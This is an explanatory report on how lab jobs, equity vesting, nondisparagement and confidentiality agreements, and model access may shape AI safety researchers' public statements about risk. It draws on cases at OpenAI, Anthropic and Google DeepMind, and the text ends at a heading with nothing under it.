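# How lab jobs, equity and model access may affect what AI safety researchers say about risk

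## Researchers who speak about AI risk and their ties to the labs

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. They also supply much of what the public hears about the danger, through interviews, testimony to legislatures, open letters and estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Many of them have a tie to a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some work for a lab, while others own shares in one, hope to be hired by one, or need a lab's permission to test its models.

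A risk statement is a public claim about how likely or how severe harm from AI is. Listeners usually assume that an expert's risk statement reflects what the expert believes. Ties to a lab give them a reason to question that assumption, because a statement that hurts the lab may also hurt the person who makes it. The worry is that researchers understate the risk, making public statements less alarming than their own beliefs. Some critics suspect the reverse, that lab staff exaggerate the danger because it makes their technology look powerful.

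### Who is speaking, and what they want from a lab

Current staff have the most at stake. Besides salary and shares, a safety researcher at a lab usually wants access to the newest models, computing power for experiments, and a say in how the company trains and releases its systems. A researcher who falls out with management can lose that influence while keeping the job.

Former staff no longer receive a salary from the lab, but they may still own shares in it. While the lab stays private, they largely depend on it for a chance to sell those shares. Many also want to stay on good terms with old colleagues, who write references and are often friends.

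Outside researchers work at universities, non-profits and foundations. Many could later take a lab job, which would pay far more than their current one. Evaluators are outside organisations or government institutes that test a lab's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the American non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They need model access, meaning permission to test a model, often before release or more deeply than customers can. Labs grant this access largely at their own discretion.

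People move between these groups. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the grantmaking foundation, where he had worked since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and he said he spoke only for himself. Showing an employer a draft is ordinary courtesy, but it also lets the employer ask for changes that readers won't know about.

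### Equity, and when its owners can sell

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or units that later turn into shares. One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated mid-level pay at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. These figures are only a rough guide.

Employees earn an equity grant in instalments, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. An employee who leaves loses any equity that has not yet vested. Many companies add an initial waiting period, called a cliff, before anything vests. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* says that tech start-ups usually make employees wait a year for the first 25% of the grant, and describes this wait as a way to keep people from leaving.

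A researcher might have an equity grant worth $1.2 million that vests over four years, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that. If the researcher quits or is dismissed after eleven months, they get nothing. At twelve months, $300,000 vests at once, followed by $25,000 every month. At eighteen months, $450,000 has vested, and the researcher would forfeit the remaining $750,000 by leaving.

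Annoying an employer is therefore especially risky in the months before the vesting cliff. OpenAI has removed this pressure. Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company halved the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop it altogether, so that new hires could take risks without fear of dismissal before their first equity arrived. OpenAI presumably meant risks in the work, but the change also means that a new hire dismissed in the third month for saying something unwelcome would leave with some equity.

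Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them, and staff may owe tax on them before they can sell any. Companies can help by arranging a sale, called a tender offer, in which holders can turn their shares into cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) summarises reporting that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years by June 2026, and that Anthropic ran its first in May 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (2025) describes a sale in which current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff with its own money, without outside investors, according to Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). Holders who want cash this way have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and may still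 have to years after they leave.

A stock market listing gives a company less power over current and former staff who hold its shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering priced at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. Most of the rest are subject to lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell before set dates. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes how these expire in stages over the following year. Once a lock-up ends, a former employee can sell through a broker without the company's help.

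Anthropic's employees remain exposed to its share price. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the reported holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

### Two contracts that outsiders confuse

A nondisparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to reveal a company's private information, but it still allows the signer to express opinions. For example, a researcher who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can say "The safety policy on the company's website is too weak to protect anyone", because anyone can read the policy. A nondisparagement agreement would forbid that statement. It would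 allow "The next model finishes training in March, and it is doing very well", which criticises nobody but would break a confidentiality agreement.

Some of the most useful warnings would break both a confidentiality agreement and a nondisparagement agreement. For example, "The company cut short its tests of the new model" is critical and rests on private knowledge. Labs have ordinary commercial reasons to keep secrets, so a confidentiality agreement alone is weak evidence that a company wants to silence critics. A nondisparagement agreement is stronger evidence, particularly if it carries a large penalty. Willison (2024) quotes a description of an OpenAI exit agreement under which departing employees could lose all their vested equity.

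### How a tie can change what the public hears

If lab staff as a group sound calmer about AI than independent researchers, the gap could have four causes, only some of which involve people holding back their views.

| How the tie acts | Example | Does the public statement match the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% refuses to work at any lab; one who puts it at 5% joins and says 5% | Yes |
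| Changed belief | A researcher joins at 30%, spends three years among optimistic colleagues, and now sincerely says 10% | Yes |
| Softened wording | A researcher who believes 30% tells a journalist that the risks "deserve serious attention" | No, it sounds milder |
| Silence | A researcher thinks a release test misses a dangerous ability and declines every invitation to discuss it | The public hears nothing |

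A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or speaks, rather than from anyone changing their view. It can mislead a listener who treats lab staff as a fair sample of experts, even if every staff member is candid. It can also make lab staff more worried than other experts, if people who worry a great deal about AI seek out safety jobs to do something about it.

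Changes in belief are harder to judge. A researcher whose estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 10% while working at a lab may have adopted colleagues' views, or may have seen good evidence that outsiders lack. Either way, the researcher believes the 10% figure, so stating it does not count as understatement, even if it is wrong.

Softened wording and silence differ from a sincere low estimate of risk because the speaker's real view is more alarming than the public version. Silence is the extreme case, since there is no statement to compare with the belief, but the audience still hears less alarm than the person feels. A promise of anonymity might lead a researcher to disclose the 30% estimate they softened for a journalist, but it would not change the answer of someone who sincerely believes 10%, because that person has no higher private estimate to disclose.

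A researcher can also leave an unusual opinion unpublished for years simply because they lack time or nobody has asked about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 people about their beliefs, partly because many ideas in the field "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". The interviewer found more opposition to standard views of AI risk than expected.

### General claims and specific claims

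A general claim is about the risk from AI as a whole, such as "There is a one in five chance that AI causes human extinction." A specific claim is about a named company, model, decision or safeguard, such as "This company released its last model before its own safety team had finished testing it."

Labs can tolerate general claims about AI risk, and their leaders have made some themselves. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a claim spreads the blame across the industry, so it gives customers no reason to switch suppliers and regulators nothing specific to investigate. A lab can even use it to justify its own work, by arguing that careful people should be the ones to build such a dangerous technology.

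Customers, courts and investors can use a specific claim, such as that a lab released a model before finishing its safety tests, to decide what to investigate and whom to hold responsible. Such a claim often depends on private information, so making it can breach a confidentiality agreement, whereas giving an opinion about extinction would not. It also implicitly criticizes identifiable colleagues. A company that tolerates forecasts of extinction may well punish an employee for saying that tests were unfinished. A lab employee's gloomy forecast is therefore poor evidence that the employee would feel free to call a recent release a mistake.

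A general claim about AI risk can also criticize the speaker's employer. For example, "No company has an adequate plan for controlling AI far more capable than people" includes the employer without naming it. A general claim also becomes riskier for the speaker when they use it to argue for a policy that would stop their employer's main business, such as a law to halt the training of all frontier models.

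### The argument that ties produce understatement

The case for suspicion runs as follows:

1. Researchers depend on labs for money, jobs, influence or model access.
2. Alarming claims put those things at risk.
3. People adjust to such risks.
4. So researchers' public statements understate their beliefs.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that nearly all lab staff, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Staff whose job is to warn of danger therefore risk "personally losing huge sums of money" by doing so, and the essay proposes paying them in cash instead. A reader raised a similar concern in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asking Carlsmith why someone about to work on Claude's character would accept equity at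 all. Carlsmith had already written in the post that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, though he conceded "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives."

Researchers may depend on their labs less than the sums of money involved suggest. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, so a well-known one can go elsewhere, and someone who has already sold millions of dollars of shares can afford to lose a job. But others need their job to pay a mortgage and keep a work visa.

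Whether an alarming claim puts a researcher's own interests at risk depends on the claim and on what the researcher has to lose. The essay's argument about equity fits someone with the power to block a release. A researcher who says something worrying to a newspaper will rarely stop a release or move the share price much, so they are more likely to endanger their job or their relations with colleagues than the value of their equity. A general claim may endanger none of these.

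Many safety researchers entered the field because the danger of AI frightened them, and their peers would think less of them for hiding it. Some will speak openly about the risk and accept the consequences. Finding out how many do requires evidence of their behaviour, since reasoning about incentives cannot settle it.

Even if researchers do adjust, they will not necessarily understate the risk. Someone under pressure may come to believe the comfortable view and state it sincerely. Safety researchers also face pressure in the other direction, because their funding and standing partly depend on other people thinking that the risk is large. The net effect could be understatement, exaggeration or very little of either, and it may differ between general and specific claims.

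### An order for the checks

It makes sense to check first what a speaker may legally say, because a contract alone can explain silence. OpenAI's departure agreements are the best-known case, and the same questions apply to staff at any lab. The next thing to check is how much equity the person still holds and could lose by speaking. After that come the person's current job, the jobs they may hope for and, for evaluators, who controls access to the models.

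Those questions need answers before it is worth asking what a particular silence shows. The next step is to test the suspicion that ties to the labs lead researchers to understate risk, by checking whether people who have left give graver warnings than they did before, and whether current staff say something different in anonymous surveys from what they say in public. The pressures that lead researchers to state higher risks come last, since they could offset any understatement found in the earlier checks.

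## What OpenAI's departure agreements required

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), published on the news site Vox. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on how to control very capable AI, had resigned from OpenAI that week, and outsiders were asking why former employees said so little. On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second report with some of the hundreds of pages of company documents leaked to the site.

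### The letter and the release

OpenAI staff held their equity as units in a holding company called Aestas. When one employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) prepared an exit packet that opens with a letter about final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops. The same letter states that the employee must sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units. According to the letter, this requirement came from the contracts under which employees had first received their units, so OpenAI could argue that they had accepted it years earlier.

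A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue a former employer, for example over discrimination or an unpaid bonus, and an employee who had read the original contract carefully might have expected nothing more. The release in the packet contains that promise, but in paragraph 14 the employee also agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The same paragraph forbids such statements about the company's directors, employees, investors and affiliates. The ban has no end date and no exception for true statements.

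This wording restricted claims about OpenAI but not general claims about AI. A cautious person with millions of dollars at stake might also have avoided criticising the whole industry, which includes OpenAI.

Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". The employee may discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but is liable if any of them passes the terms on. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The packet's wording covers the agreement's "terms" rather than its existence, but the difference is small in practice, because a former employee who told a reporter "I can't criticise OpenAI because of something I signed" would have disclosed the most important term. Journalists therefore could not simply ask former staff whether they were free to speak.

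Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. Paragraph 11 entitled OpenAI to recover the units and its legal fees if it could establish that they had broken the agreement. Most disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the loser would pay the winner's costs where the law allowed. Someone who wanted to publish a critical essay three years after leaving therefore risked losing the equity and paying both their own legal costs and OpenAI's.

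The agreement still let a former employee give information to a state or federal agency, obey a court order, or exercise rights that US labour law does not let people sign away, including the right of workers to act together over their working conditions. Former employees could therefore report a safety concern to a government agency, though whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements. The agreement had no similar exception for speaking to journalists or the public.

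The confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined OpenAI still barred them from revealing private information after they left, whether or not they signed the departure agreement.

### Seven-day deadlines and the threat to block sales

The letter gave employees 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks to review it, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said this was "true for everyone".

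On paper, an employee who missed the seven-day deadline still had 53 days to sign a release. But they would presumably have needed OpenAI to send a new one, and the representatives' emails did not suggest that it would. A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract that may determine what happens to several million dollars. Most of the former employees gave in, according to Vox.

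One departing employee who declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice received a different threat. OpenAI warned him in later documents that, if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own his units, but someone in that position could have $2 million of equity on paper and be unable to use any of it to buy a house.

Vox traced these powers to documents governing the holding company. Besides the 60-day rule, the documents let the company decide who could take part in tender offers and gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Even employees with no plans to leave might therefore have lost equity from earlier years, as well as future pay, if they angered management and were dismissed. Vox did not report any case in which the company had used its power over dismissed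 employees' equity.

When Vox asked about tender offers, an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This addressed a worry about people who join competitors, but the spokesperson did not say whether someone who refused to sign the departure agreement, or who criticised OpenAI, could sell.

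### Threatening earned equity and paying for silence

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a nondisparagement agreement. A researcher with $2 million of vested equity who refused a $100,000 offer of this kind would still leave with the $2 million. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the same researcher would gain no money by signing and could lose the $2 million by refusing. The only benefit the packet's release lists for signing is that the employee keeps the units that had already vested.

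A large enough payment could silence someone as effectively as a threat to their equity, since breaking either agreement costs money once a person has signed. But a company that buys silence has to pay each person, so it has a reason to do so only where it expects trouble. A threat costs the company nothing if people give in to it, so OpenAI could apply it to everyone. The penalty also grew with the amount of equity a person had earned, so long-serving staff, who often knew the most about the company, tended to have the most to lose.

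The threat was also harder to plan for. Vox reported that OpenAI staff tended to assume that vested equity was theirs. Someone who had counted on that money for a house or their children's education would learn of the condition only on leaving, perhaps with a week to decide whether to sign.

It is unclear whether the threat would have held up in court. OpenAI could argue that the units had always come with a duty to sign a release, while a former employee could reply that a release of claims does not ordinarily include a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But even a weak legal threat can keep people from speaking if they would have to risk most of their savings to challenge it.

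### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing the departure agreement. He wrote that he had quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). On the forum LessWrong, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he said it was unclear how to value it.

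Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity to leave without signing, but OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts may be honest, because Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and the 60 days may not have run out before OpenAI changed its policy in May. The strength of the pressure on him depended on what he believed when he decided, and he had good reason then to think that the money was gone.

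Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also helped make the arrangement public. Anyone who signed would have risked their equity by describing the terms, but he had made no such promise and could say openly what leaving had cost him. Such an agreement can stay secret for years if everyone signs it. According to Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, the equity provision had existed since 2019.

Kokotajlo's case shows that the threat did not silence everyone, but also how much a person had to be willing to lose, or thought they had to lose, to resist it. Some people with the same worries had children to support or no other savings, and might have signed even though they were just as sincere.

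### What Altman said and what executives had signed

On 18 May, the day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

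The documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the company's head of human resources, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day requirement. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The three signatures on the holding company's documents, which included powers to cancel equity and control sales, were all Altman's and dated 10 April 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which bears the same date, opens with a notice that the company's duty to its mission, ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, comes before any duty to make a profit. A person close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put this mission first had instead created "multiple ways to retaliate" against departing critics.

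Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that Altman had known about the provision. They prove that he formally approved the company's powers over vested equity, but not that he had read every clause or knew how staff were using those powers in emails to departing employees. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft for them. Still, a clause that let the company cancel pay its staff had already earned was not a minor detail, and Vox reported that the subject came up in several places in the documents. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge.

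Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month before the first report, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. If that is right, some people at OpenAI knew about the provision for several weeks before any public apology.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any equity is easier to accept, since no former employee in Vox's reports described a cancellation. But this is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because the company would never have to carry it out if nearly everyone signed and then stayed quiet.

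### The release of May 2024

After the second report, OpenAI went further and said in a statement to Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from those they had already signed. In a memo, it told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce nondisparagement or nonsolicitation terms (agreements not to recruit the company's staff or interfere with its business relationships).

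The public statement made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the former employee. A fair reason for the exception is that cancelling only the employee's promise would leave OpenAI bound by its own. But people usually have to negotiate to get such a promise from OpenAI, which is easier for those who are senior or leaving after a dispute. The exception may therefore cover some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI made its decisions.

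OpenAI did not say how many people had signed the agreements, how many it had released, or how many had mutual agreements. The announcement probably protected anyone the memo failed to reach, since the company would have struggled to enforce terms it had publicly given up. But someone who had left years earlier and missed the news might have gone on believing that the old terms applied.

Former employees still had reasons to be cautious after the release, because they were still bound by confidentiality agreements and depended on OpenAI to arrange sales of their equity. Vox noted that the company had not promised to let people sell regardless of whether they had signed or had criticised it. Former staff took part in later share sales, including the $6.6 billion sale in 2025, so OpenAI did not exclude them as a group, though this does not establish whether it ever excluded a particular critic.

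### Evidence from the Musk lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had accused them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. One of the former employees, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the nondisparagement agreements (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, Markov was referring to a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the signed documents.

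Markov's declaration adds an employee's account of what Altman told staff in private. But his conclusion that it was a lie seems to rest largely on the same signatures that everyone else could see. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which gave him a possible motive to criticise OpenAI and also made it safer for him to do so. The judge rejected the former employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide, so her decision was not a finding that Markov was wrong.

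On 17 May 2024, in the week of the disclosures, a former OpenAI executive, presumably Leike, published a series of posts explaining why he left. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded the posts as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The judge also rejected Musk's argument that the posts were relevant to whether he had sued in time. Neither ruling addressed whether the posts were accurate.

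According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer told Altman at the trial in May 2026 that four former colleagues had testified that he had lied to or misled them, and Altman said he did not agree. One of the four, former board member Tasha McCauley, said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. This testimony gives some reason to be wary of Altman's account of the exit agreements, but it is indirect evidence because McCauley was describing his dealings with the board, not the agreements.

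Rosie Campbell, a safety employee who left OpenAI at the end of 2024, also testified. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of safety work her team had done. She made this specific criticism in court, after OpenAI had dropped the standard nondisparagement clause, so it is a poor guide to what she would have said in a newspaper interview under the old agreement.

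### How much silence the agreements can explain

The documents and emails show that OpenAI could punish former staff who criticised it, and that it threatened to do so. If someone who left before the change in May 2024 has not criticised OpenAI publicly, that is therefore only weak evidence that they had no criticism to make. The agreement explains low public estimates of the chance of extinction much less well, since it did not stop anyone from giving high ones.

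It is much harder to say how many people withheld a risk statement because of the agreement. That number includes only former employees who had a worrying view, wanted to make it public, and kept quiet because of this contract. Many would have stayed silent anyway. Some thought OpenAI was doing a good job, while others did not want to hurt their friends or could not explain their concerns without revealing confidential information. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most of the company's staff in June 2024 as apparently content, and noted that many people still wanted to work there.

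If the agreement had been holding back much criticism, more should have appeared once OpenAI released people from it. Within weeks, a group of whistleblowers did publicly accuse the company of putting profits and growth first. But this criticism might have come out even without the release, because Leike and others had just resigned and journalists were eager to hear from anyone who had worked there. Leike had posted his complaints about OpenAI's safety culture on 17 May, before the company announced that it was releasing anyone.

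Former employees who signed and were later released could help settle the matter by saying what they would have published, and when, if they had been free to. A few clear examples would show that the agreement had kept real warnings from the public. The total number of warnings withheld would still be uncertain without a count of everyone who signed, which OpenAI is best placed to provide.

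## Checking what a researcher at any lab is free to say

OpenAI's departure agreements were unusually harsh because they threatened vested equity, but a contract with a milder penalty can also keep a researcher quiet. Five questions help to establish what any speaker was free to say:

1. Does the contract bar criticism, or only the disclosure of private information?
2. How long does it last? A company can usually punish a current employee's criticism without any special clause, by dismissing or sidelining them. A clause matters more if it continues after they leave.
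3. May the signer mention it? If not, the audience cannot make allowance for it.
4. What would breaking it cost? The answer could be a few months' severance pay, a lawsuit or most of a family's savings.
5. Has the company waived it in writing, and does the waiver cover this person and this subject?

It also helps to know when the person signed. People who sign when they leave a company know what they are agreeing not to say, but those who sign when they join have not yet seen anything there to criticise and may forget the clause.

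Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but an interviewer can ask, "Have you signed anything that limits your criticism of the company?" A plain "no" is useful because a false one could embarrass the speaker later. A refusal to answer is harder to interpret, since the person may have signed a secret agreement or may just consider their contracts private.

### Anthropic's concealed agreements

After the disclosures about OpenAI, people asked about other labs. In mid-2024 it emerged that Anthropic had asked some departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied in a public online discussion that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay for giving up legal claims, and in some employment contracts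 outside the US.

McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He said anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

A former employee disputed that word, writing that their own agreement had been "very explicit" that they could not discuss its terms or existence. Another participant, who had seen some of the agreements, also said there was nothing ambiguous about them. The former employee thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then replied that it was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, in effect conceding the point.

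OpenAI's agreements explicitly banned former staff from disclosing that they had signed one. If the agreements had merely been unclear on this point, a careful person could have told a journalist that they had signed. This difference affects how to read the silence of former staff before mid-2024.

Probably only a minority of former staff signed the agreements. Companies mostly offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one person who resigned in 2023 reported not being offered any. But people who have lost their jobs are more likely than most to have complaints, so the agreements may have silenced more criticism than one would expect from the number of signers.

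Refusing to sign also cost much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because it meant losing only the severance pay. One participant in the discussion, who ran a start-up, said that both severance templates they had received from advisers contained a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause. If that is typical, Anthropic may have adopted the terms without much thought. A secrecy clause can be used innocently to stop departing staff from comparing payments, but it also hides the ban on criticism, whether or not anyone intended it to.

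Anthropic's 2024 waiver left two gaps. It covered safety concerns, so it was unclear whether someone could criticise the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also made an exception for mutual agreements. The former employee who had disputed McCandlish's wording later reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement.

Anthropic has since put a narrower promise into its published safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company promises not to impose nondisparagement terms that could "impede or discourage" staff, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. It may still offer agreements with a nondisparagement clause, but the clause must let signers raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

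This means a former employee can now tell an interviewer about such a clause. But the promise does not define a safety concern. "Anthropic released this model before finishing its tests" clearly qualifies, while "Anthropic is trying to weaken a bill on AI safety" is debatable, so a cautious person who could lose severance pay might not say it. The promise is also voluntary. Anthropic's board can change the policy, as it did several times in 2026, although the company has committed to publishing any new version by the day it takes effect.

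### Reporting a concern inside the company

A researcher who cannot speak publicly may still be able to complain internally. Under the same policy, Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its safety rules, anonymously if they wish. They can send the report to the executive responsible for the policy or to at least one executive who does not answer to that person. If the complaint is about the responsible executive's conduct, a board member must be one of the possible recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and update its board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

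Anthropic published its detailed reporting procedure in December 2025. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, describes it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) as the second from a major AI company, after OpenAI's in October 2024. AIWI found that the procedure covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. A researcher who believes the company is following its rules, but that the rules are too weak, would therefore have nothing to report under this procedure.

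Four of the six companies AIWI tracked, including Google DeepMind, had not published a full policy at that time. Outsiders cannot judge a policy they have not seen, and even a good written policy may work badly. The number of reports, and what happened to the people who made them, would be better evidence of how well a policy works.

AIWI also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that give staff a reason to hesitate before complaining internally. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first complained inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These are different groups, so the figures do not measure the risk of complaining internally. Still, a difference is unsurprising, because a company can only punish a whistleblower it knows about, and an internal complaint often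 reveals who that is. Anonymity offers limited protection if, for example, only three people had access to the test results in the complaint.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

One resignation made Google DeepMind's ban on criticism widely known. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she spoke out despite having signed a lifetime nondisparagement agreement. Liguori had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

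Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Its report relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current workers, who feared retaliation if they were named, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google has not disclosed how many people have the clause in their contracts.

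A Google executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also said it had removed the ban on criticism after employment from new hires' contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that existing staff wanted the company to change their contracts too, so that they would not have to rely on its statement about enforcement.

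Their worry is reasonable, because an executive can leave and a company can change its position. An English court might well refuse to let Google sue someone who had relied on its assurance, but that person would have to pay lawyers to find out. The assurance also covers only former employees. Current DeepMind staff remain under the ban, and Google could discipline them for public criticism even without it.

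Google may soon go further. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was looking to amend existing contracts, which would replace the assurance with something staff could enforce. Around 1,200 London employees were also about to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no equally restrictive clause at any other frontier lab. OpenAI's old departure agreement also applied for life and carried a more definite penalty, but OpenAI had dropped it two years earlier.

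The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats one DeepMind employee's conclusion from Google's assurance: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Lawyers may instead have copied a standard clause into contracts without anyone reviewing it, though the motive makes little difference to someone who is afraid of being sued.

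It is harder to say how much criticism the clause prevented. The day after Liguori resigned, the researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in war because of their contracts. His post appears in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). The two employees who spoke to the Post described similar fears. But some colleagues apparently discovered the clause only when they checked their contracts after Liguori left, so it cannot explain why they had said nothing before. The publicity may even have made them more cautious until Google announced that it would not enforce the clause.

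Like OpenAI's old agreement, the clause restricts specific claims, such as Liguori's objections to Google's military contracts, much more than general claims about AI.

### The requests of the Right to Warn letter

More than two years earlier, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs had asked companies to give up clauses of this kind. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2024, shortly after the disclosures about OpenAI. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them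 involved nothing illegal.

The signatories made four requests. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They wanted current and former staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted companies to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

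Companies can easily grant the first request, and OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done so. The fourth is much more contentious because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish information that the company had a legal right to keep secret. An employee could misjudge the danger, or reveal details that helped someone misuse a model. The signatories answered that an adequate process for raising concerns should come first, so that nobody needs to publish secrets. This depends on an independent body that staff trust and companies are willing to brief.

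The list of signatories is some evidence of pressure. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones, while a current DeepMind employee used his own name. Four people are too few to compare the companies, and employees may want anonymity for reasons other than fear of their employer. Still, the anonymous signatories evidently thought it was risky to ask for permission to criticise, even after OpenAI had withdrawn its standard nondisparagement clause.

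### Whom the law protects

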